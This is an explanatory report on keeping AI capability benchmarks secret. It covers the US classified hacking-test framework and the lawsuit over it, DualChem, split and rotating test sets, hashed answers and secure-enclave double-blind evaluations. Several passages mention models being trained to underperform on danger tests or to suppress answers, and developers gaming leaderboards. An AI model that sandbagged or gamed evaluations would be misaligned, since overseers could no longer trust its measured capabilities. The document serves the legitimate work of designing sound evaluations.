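Governments can keep more information secret than companies can. In the United States, CAISI had been the main federal body testing AI models. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. As a civilian body, CAISI could publish some of its findings.

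President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before any other organisation, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The agencies also had to create a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and participating developers submit it for review. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory pre-clearance.

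David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, defended these terms. He wrote that an earlier draft had a 90-day review and that cutting it to 30 days would let companies comply without delaying releases. He described the framework as covering only models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not small updates.

CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments about a week after the signing. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. By November the centre had been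 renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre kept testing models in private, but its findings may have had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The UK institute also withholds its test items, but it publishes results. Developers' system cards for these models list several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI.

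The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The group argues that models should undergo rigorous testing but that the public should know how the government decides (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

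So far the lawsuit has produced very little. In September the government released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 it refused to release any of a further 30 records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises the government's index of the records. It gives these details:

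- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government's grounds for withholding it include national security and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.
- A draft executive order covers the legal authority for the framework. The government claims that it is protected as confidential advice.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The government says that it derived these names from companies' confidential customer lists.

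Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these grounds are valid.

### The arguments for and against classifying it

Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect, which is a good reason to classify the test items. Keeping the cutoff secret also prevents a developer from tuning a model to score just below it.

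Hickok objects to how much else is secret. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but researchers, journalists and smaller developers won't know the threshold, how officials chose it, or whether they apply it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Semafor compares the arrangement with secret tests for drugs or car safety, which nobody would trust.

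The comparison with cars is only partly fair. Car makers can know every detail of a crash test because a car designed to survive the crash really is safer in such a crash, whereas a model trained on the answers to a hacking test may only have memorised them. This is a reason to hide the test items from the public, but not to hide what kinds of ability the test covers or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold.

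Semafor's columnist also argues that critics shouldn't fear that the government is hiding a working safety test, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could be useful for both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private. This is plausible, but if that is the framework's purpose, nobody should treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe to release.

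The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) accepts the classification but proposes adding outside review. It points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. FrontierMath's faults suggest that such errors are likely. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they already have secure facilities and staff with clearances, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which wouldn't reveal anything about the benchmark.

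These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency, would designate the assessors. The centres could probably catch a wrong answer key, but it is less clear that they would object publicly if the agency applied its threshold unevenly.

### Two more open federal tests

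While the government was withholding the framework, it was involved in two other tests whose designs have been disclosed in much more detail. One is DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the federal testing centre and announced in October 2026. People with doctorate-level expertise reviewed its 600 chemistry questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, in that the same procedure could serve a good or a bad purpose. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

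Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent, which leaves room for the test to separate better models. With 600 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. Scale also compared the models' judgements of how hazardous each question was with experts' judgements, and found large differences. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

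Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the data is "held out" and that models had never seen it. He argued that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. His claim that models had never seen the questions may have been true when Scale wrote them, but if Scale tested closed models over their developers' APIs, those developers have now received all 600. Scale could limit the damage by keeping some questions unused for a later round, then checking whether newer models do unexpectedly well on those already used.

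The warning in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also applies here, because Scale became known for selling human-labelled training data to AI developers. Fenkell answers that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This keeps the test maker out of the decision, but it doesn't remove any bias Scale's experts may have introduced when writing or grading the questions.

NIST started its evaluation programme, which uses unreleased data, in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part. Someone with an original dataset can submit it with a task and learn how leading models perform on it. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same measures. The first tasks are for models that handle both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

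| | Classified hacking benchmark | DualChem | NIST's evaluation programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the items | Federal agencies | Scale AI, working with the federal centre | Outside data providers |
| Whose models take the test | Participating developers' most advanced models | About 30 leading models | Leading models and any that developers submit |
| Who learns the results | The agencies and presumably the developer | The public, in summary | The participants |
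| What the public knows of the design | That it measures advanced hacking ability | Its size, subjects and purpose | Its subjects and the rules for taking part |

Under NIST's arrangement, different parties do the jobs that a developer with an in-house test does alone. The person who writes the questions doesn't run the test, and the developer doesn't choose which models to compare with its own. This would suit dangerous-capability tests in some ways, since a virologist could contribute hard questions without giving them to every developer. But the leading developers keep their model weights secret. If they won't submit a model to NIST's sealed environment, NIST has to test it over an API, which gives the developer the questions.

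## Sharing a test without publishing its items

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise between public and private tests, in which the owner publishes a test's design but not its questions, answers, marking rules, scoring formula or any thresholds. Outsiders could then judge what the test measures and how strong the evidence for that is, while developers would have no questions to train on.

Truong and colleagues want to hide a test's marking rules because developers can exploit them. Their example is Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes with a publicly known formula. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. But hiding the formula wouldn't have stopped Meta from picking its best result. In a danger test, hiding the rules would also let a developer keep secret the details that readers need to interpret the results. Ho and Berg,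 for example, couldn't interpret one of Anthropic's thresholds without the marking scheme. The owner of a danger test could publish the range of scores, the threshold and a general marking scheme, and hide only the detailed rubric for each question, which gives away answers.

### Why hidden or random items make gaming less worthwhile

The strategic argument treats testing as a game in which the evaluator chooses a test and the developer then decides how to spend its effort. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the questions in some subject. With a month's work, its developer can either make it memorise the answers to 100 particular questions or train it more broadly, so that it solves 45 per cent. If the test consists of those 100 questions, memorising raises the score from 40 to 100, while broad training raises it to 45. If the evaluator instead draws 100 questions at random from a public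 pool of 2,000, about five of the memorised ones will come up, and the model would have solved two of those anyway. Memorising now adds 3 points and broad training still adds 5, so the developer gains more by training the model honestly. If the pool is secret, the developer can't memorise any of the answers.

Truong and colleagues support this with results from economics and computer science. Braverman and Garg studied people who put effort into changing their behaviour to get a better result from an automated classifier. They found that the best balance between the classifier's accuracy and this effort requires some randomness in the classifier. Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied an employer who announces two possible sets of weights for rewarding several kinds of work, then picks one at random. A worker who doesn't know which set will apply has to spread their effort across the tasks. This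 scheme can work better than any fully open one if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks they find easy.

Other results show drawbacks to secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a classifier's rule can make it less accurate, particularly when its owner doesn't know what people think the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues found that people can work out a hidden rule by pooling their results, which favours those with better-informed friends. In AI testing, developers could similarly compare the scores of many model variants to infer what a fixed secret test contains.

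None of these studies is about AI tests, and the analogy assumes that the developer wants a high score, whereas on a danger test it may want a low one. Hidden items would still stop it from suppressing the answers to particular questions, but weak elicitation or refusal of the whole subject lowers the score whichever questions are asked. Secrecy therefore protects a danger test better against inflated scores than against deflated ones. The argument that an open test can help developers improve at whatever it measures is also weaker here, because such improvement is useful for medical advice but not for building weapons.

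### Face recognition and the SAT

Truong and colleagues' closest working example in computing is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies submit their software to NIST, which runs all of it on the same private images under the same conditions. NIST often keeps the images secret even after a round of testing ends, but it publishes the test protocols and detailed results. These include how often each system wrongly matches two different people, how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person, and whether errors are more common for some groups. Truong and colleagues still rate the design as only moderately open, because outsiders can't see much of the specific tasks.

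This works because the companies hand over their software, so NIST never has to send them the images. Leading AI developers rarely hand over their model weights in this way.

The SAT, the American university entrance test, also combines secret questions with a public design. The College Board, which runs it, supervises the exams and forbids candidates to disclose live questions. It publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. Truong and colleagues point out that secrecy is easier to maintain with human candidates, who remember only a few questions, than with a model behind an API.

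The bigger difference may be in the evidence. The College Board can wait four years and compare SAT scores with students' grades. Nobody can ethically check a bioweapons test against how many weapons people later build, so its owner must rely on trials with harmless substitute tasks. Even with a fully public design, a test for dangerous capabilities would give readers much weaker evidence than the SAT does.

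### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is the best example of a danger test that several developers report even though its questions aren't openly available. A reader can't judge the risk of contamination from a published score alone, because the score doesn't reveal the terms on which the developer received the questions, such as any promise to avoid logging them or to delete its copy afterwards.

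Reflection, an AI company, used a version with 279 questions for its *Beam Model Technical Report* and reports results on the 107 that are text-only. The expert baseline on these is 21.1 per cent, close to the usual 22.1 per cent. But scores on the smaller set are less precise. At a score of 50 per cent, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points on 107 questions, compared with about 3 on 279.

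Each expert answered only questions in their own specialities, so comparing the experts' average with a model's overall score is slightly unfair if some specialities have harder questions. Comparing each expert with the model on the same questions avoids this problem. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts in this comparison.

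The form of the questions makes a larger difference than the choice of baseline. In the harder form, the model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. If a question has five options, a random guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right in the single-answer form, but only about 3 per cent in the harder form, which has 31 possible selections. A model that knows one correct answer but not the others also loses the point.

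Scores from different developers are therefore comparable only if the developers used the same form, subset and version. SecureBio's own results don't have this problem. For example, when SecureBio tested one company's model before release, it could report that the model had beaten every other model it had tested on the virology questions.

Developers have run the test themselves, so the companies whose scores matter most have seen its questions, though the public has not. Withholding the questions from the public keeps them off the web, where they could enter training data by accident, but the companies still have to keep their own copies out of that data. SecureBio could check whether they have done so if it had some questions that it had never given to any developer.

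### Splitting a test in two

A split test has a published part and a hidden part, and an evaluator looks for a gap between a model's scores on them. LAB-Bench, the biology test that developers borrowed for safety testing, released about 80 per cent of its questions and kept the rest private to watch for contamination.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how models respond to hazardous prompts in twelve categories, so it measures safeguards, not dangerous ability. Of its more than 24,000 prompts, MLCommons has published 1,200 from a larger practice set as a demonstration. The official test uses hidden prompts, and MLCommons holds others in reserve that no model has processed. Developers can use the public prompts to check that their software works and to see what kind of behaviour the test penalises, without learning the official ones.

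Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on 500 published questions and 80 per cent on 100 hidden ones. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores:

√(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = √(0.00018 + 0.0016) ≈ 0.042

The gap is 10 points with a standard error of about 4.2, so the true gap probably lies between 2 and 18 points. If the two sets were equally hard and nothing had leaked, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

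Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hidden set. Doubling the published set to 1,000 questions would reduce the standard error only to 4.1, but doubling the hidden set to 200 would reduce it to 3.1. An owner with 600 questions in total could lower the standard error to 2.9 by splitting them evenly, but outsiders would then have 200 fewer questions to study and check for mistakes.

Even if the gap isn't due to chance, contamination is only one explanation:

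- The hidden questions may be harder. An owner who withholds the most hazardous ones, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP, makes this likely.
- More hazardous questions may also trigger more refusals, which lower the score if refusals count as failures.
- The hidden set may have more wrong answer keys, because outsiders find mistakes in the published questions and the owner corrects them.
- The evaluator may have run the two parts differently, for example with a different prompt or token budget.

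An owner can avoid the first two problems by choosing the hidden questions at random before publishing the others. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can test an older model whose training ended before publication. If that model also scores about 10 points lower on the hidden questions, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both parts, contamination becomes much more likely for the newer model.

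A model that scores about the same on the published and private questions may still have been trained on the published ones, because that training can raise its scores on the private ones too. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a model can also score lower on the published questions if training has suppressed its answers to them.

### Replacing old items

Hidden questions become less secret each time they are used to test a model, so the evaluator eventually has to replace them. The simplest method is to do this on a schedule. If the evaluator replaces the oldest quarter of the questions every three months, no question stays in use for more than a year. Developers take months to train a new model, so a question that leaks today does no harm if the evaluator retires it before testing that model.

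In MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026), the consortium describes a system that it is building to replace AILuminate's prompts according to how well they still work, and not by the calendar. It plans to use item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ gets an item right is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

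Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1 and b = 0, models of ability 0 and 1 succeed 50 and 73 per cent of the time, but models of ability 4 and 5 succeed 98 and 99 per cent of the time, so the item is due for replacement once models reach that level. For AILuminate, "ability" would mean how reliably a model responds safely.

MLCommons also looks for prompts whose results have become closely correlated, since these add little information. After each change, it checks that all twelve hazard categories still have enough prompts at different levels of difficulty, and its writers work next on any shortages. Replacing prompts this way is more efficient than replacing them on a schedule, but it gives the test's owner more discretion. An owner could retire prompts that embarrass a supporter and claim that they had stopped working,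 so the rules for retirement need to be public even if the prompts aren't. MLCommons says it intends to publish the rules and keep a record of who wrote each prompt and why.

Producing enough new prompts creates another risk to secrecy. MLCommons used contracted suppliers for the original set and now plans to accept prompts from its members' volunteers and from approved people among the public. This should make the prompts more varied, but many more people will know some of them. MLCommons also has agreements with developers so that their abuse filters don't block the test's thousands of harmful prompts. These agreements make large-scale testing possible, but developers also learn from them which traffic comes from the test.

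MLCommons cites some evidence that its approach is better than usual. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* rated 26 popular benchmarks on how likely they are to mislead their users. On longevity, the median score was 5 out of 100 and AILuminate scored 75. These scores reflect the precautions each benchmark's developers take, so they don't show how long AILuminate will remain useful.

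### Tests with no answer key

Irregular's FrontierCyber, from June 2026, takes renewal further by using real systems with no planted flaws. A model can't succeed by recalling someone's solution to the challenge. There is also no answer key to leak, so the evaluator must check whether any attack the model reports works.

A drawback of testing on real systems is that nobody knows the maximum score. If a model finds no flaw in a system, there may be none that anyone could find. The systems also change as their owners repair them, so Irregular ties each score to a dated snapshot. Suppose one model breaks into three systems in the June snapshot and another breaks into five in the December one. The second model may be better, or the December systems may have been easier to attack.

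Running both models on the same snapshot solves only part of this problem. By December, researchers may have published some of the flaws in the June software, and a newer model's training data may include those reports. The fairest comparison tests both models soon after the date of the snapshot.

### Comparing scores from different editions

Every kind of renewal makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose model X scored 60 per cent on last year's edition of a test, and model Y scores 66 per cent on this year's. If the new edition is harder, Y's real lead over X is larger than 6 points, but readers can't tell this from the two scores alone.

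Exam boards deal with this by including anchor items, which are the same in both editions. Suppose 40 of the 100 items are anchors:

| | Anchor items (40) | Other items (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, last year's edition | 24 correct (60%) | 36 correct (60%) | 60% |
| Model Y, this year's edition | 30 correct (75%) | 36 correct (60%) | 66% |

X's odds of success on the anchors are 1.5 and Y's are 3, twice as high. Y's odds on the new items are 1.5, so if Y has the same advantage there, X's odds would be 0.75, a success rate of about 43 per cent. X would then have got about 26 of the new items right as well as 24 anchors, for a total of 50 per cent. The fair comparison is between Y's 66 per cent and this estimated 50 per cent for X, a gain of 16 points.

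This estimate is rough, because the 15-point improvement on only 40 anchors has a standard error of up to about 10 points, though the error is smaller if both models tend to fail the same items. The anchors are also the items most likely to leak, because they stay in use the longest. If Y had memorised some of them, it would seem to have improved more than it had, and the new items would seem harder than they were. An owner can replace some of the anchors in each edition, so that consecutive editions always share some items, but the errors then accumulate. If each link between editions adds an independent error of 5 points, a comparison across four links has an error of about 10.

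Running an old model on the new edition is simpler when the model is still available. AILuminate routinely does something similar, since it grades a model by comparing its rate of unsafe responses with that of reference models, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. If a new edition is harder, the reference models should do worse on it too. This works best with open-weight reference models, because the evaluator can keep unchanged copies indefinitely.

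### Keeping secrets from each other

In all these arrangements, an evaluator that tests a closed model through its developer's API still gives away the questions. Three methods could avoid this, but each relies on trust somewhere else:

| Method | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the evaluator | Who still needs to be trusted | Use on a leading developer's language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
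| Trusted third party | Questions and answers | Weights | The third party, with both secrets | No known case in which a developer gave up its weights to protect a test |
| Hashed answers | Answers, unless someone guesses them | Weights | The developer, to run the test honestly | No published result known |
| Secure hardware | Questions, answers and the model's responses | Weights | The chip maker and the cloud company | A pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

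A third party can keep the test items secret from the developer and the model secret from the test's creator only if it receives both, as NIST does with face recognition. Independent evaluators of language models rarely receive the weights, but they can earn trust in other ways. SecureBio, for instance, discloses who paid for each assessment and which versions of a model it could use, and it refuses funding that depends on the results. These rules make its conclusions more believable but don't hide its questions from the developer.

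In 2023, Paul Bricman proposed Hashmarks, a method for sharing a test with hashed answers. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but the only practical way to recover the text from the string is by guessing. A test owner publishes each question with the hash of its correct answer, so the answer itself is never published in readable form. A developer runs the questions on its own computers, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. The model's weights never leave the company.

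Hashing the answers leaves the questions public, so it gives no protection when the question itself is hazardous. It also works badly for multiple-choice questions, since an attacker needs to hash only four letters. Longer answers are safer, but an attacker can sometimes find them by trying every candidate. If the answer is one of a million known chemicals and each hash takes a second, one computer could try them all in 12 days and a thousand computers in 17 minutes. An attacker with a shortlist could use the hash to confirm the right answer almost at once. The match must also be exact, because "worn sprocket" and "worn sprockets" produce completely different hashes. Hashing therefore suits short factual answers that are hard to guess, not open-ended plans.

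Secure hardware protects more. *Double Blind Evals* describes how a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, can run a private test on a private model. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. It also produces a signed record of the software that is running, which outsiders can check against the software they expect. The evaluation then goes as follows:

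1. One party starts the enclave, and both check the signed record.
2. The developer uploads its weights and the code for running the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and the code for scoring the answers.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, with any trade secrets blacked out.
4. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve, and it sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

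The blacked-out code could secretly copy the questions and send them out. To prevent this, the software lets that code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach a network. The evaluator can therefore be sure, without reading the code, that it can't send the questions anywhere.

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Anthropic and the UK institute tried an earlier version in 2024 with only public material. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. In August 2026, OpenMined, Google and their partners announced the first pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate's reserve prompts, which included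 prompts on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical account gives reasons for more caution. The engineers couldn't rebuild the model from open-source parts alone, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of what was running. The usual guarantee assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user, but in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model. Nothing suggests that Google looked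 at the prompts, but their secrecy still depended partly on Google's honesty.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the responses and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, so the pilot also left the public with nothing to compare. The method would have allowed publication, since the parties choose in advance who receives the result.

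Evaluators would also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. The hardware can prove which file ran, but a developer could supply a weaker version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could confirm that the two models match and reveal only the final result to each side. It adds that hiding the test's content would help stop a developer from training a model to underperform on particular tasks, which is the more relevant concern when testing for dangerous capabilities.

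Tests of dangerous ability will be harder to run this way than tests that only check responses to prompts. A hacking agent needs tools and target computers, so the evaluator would have to put these inside the protected environment or allow some connections out of it. Leading models are also much larger than Flash Lite, which ran on a single graphics chip, and would need many protected machines working together. The computing overhead seems manageable. *Double Blind Evals* puts it below 5 per cent, citing Nvidia's measurements, and reports that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computation.
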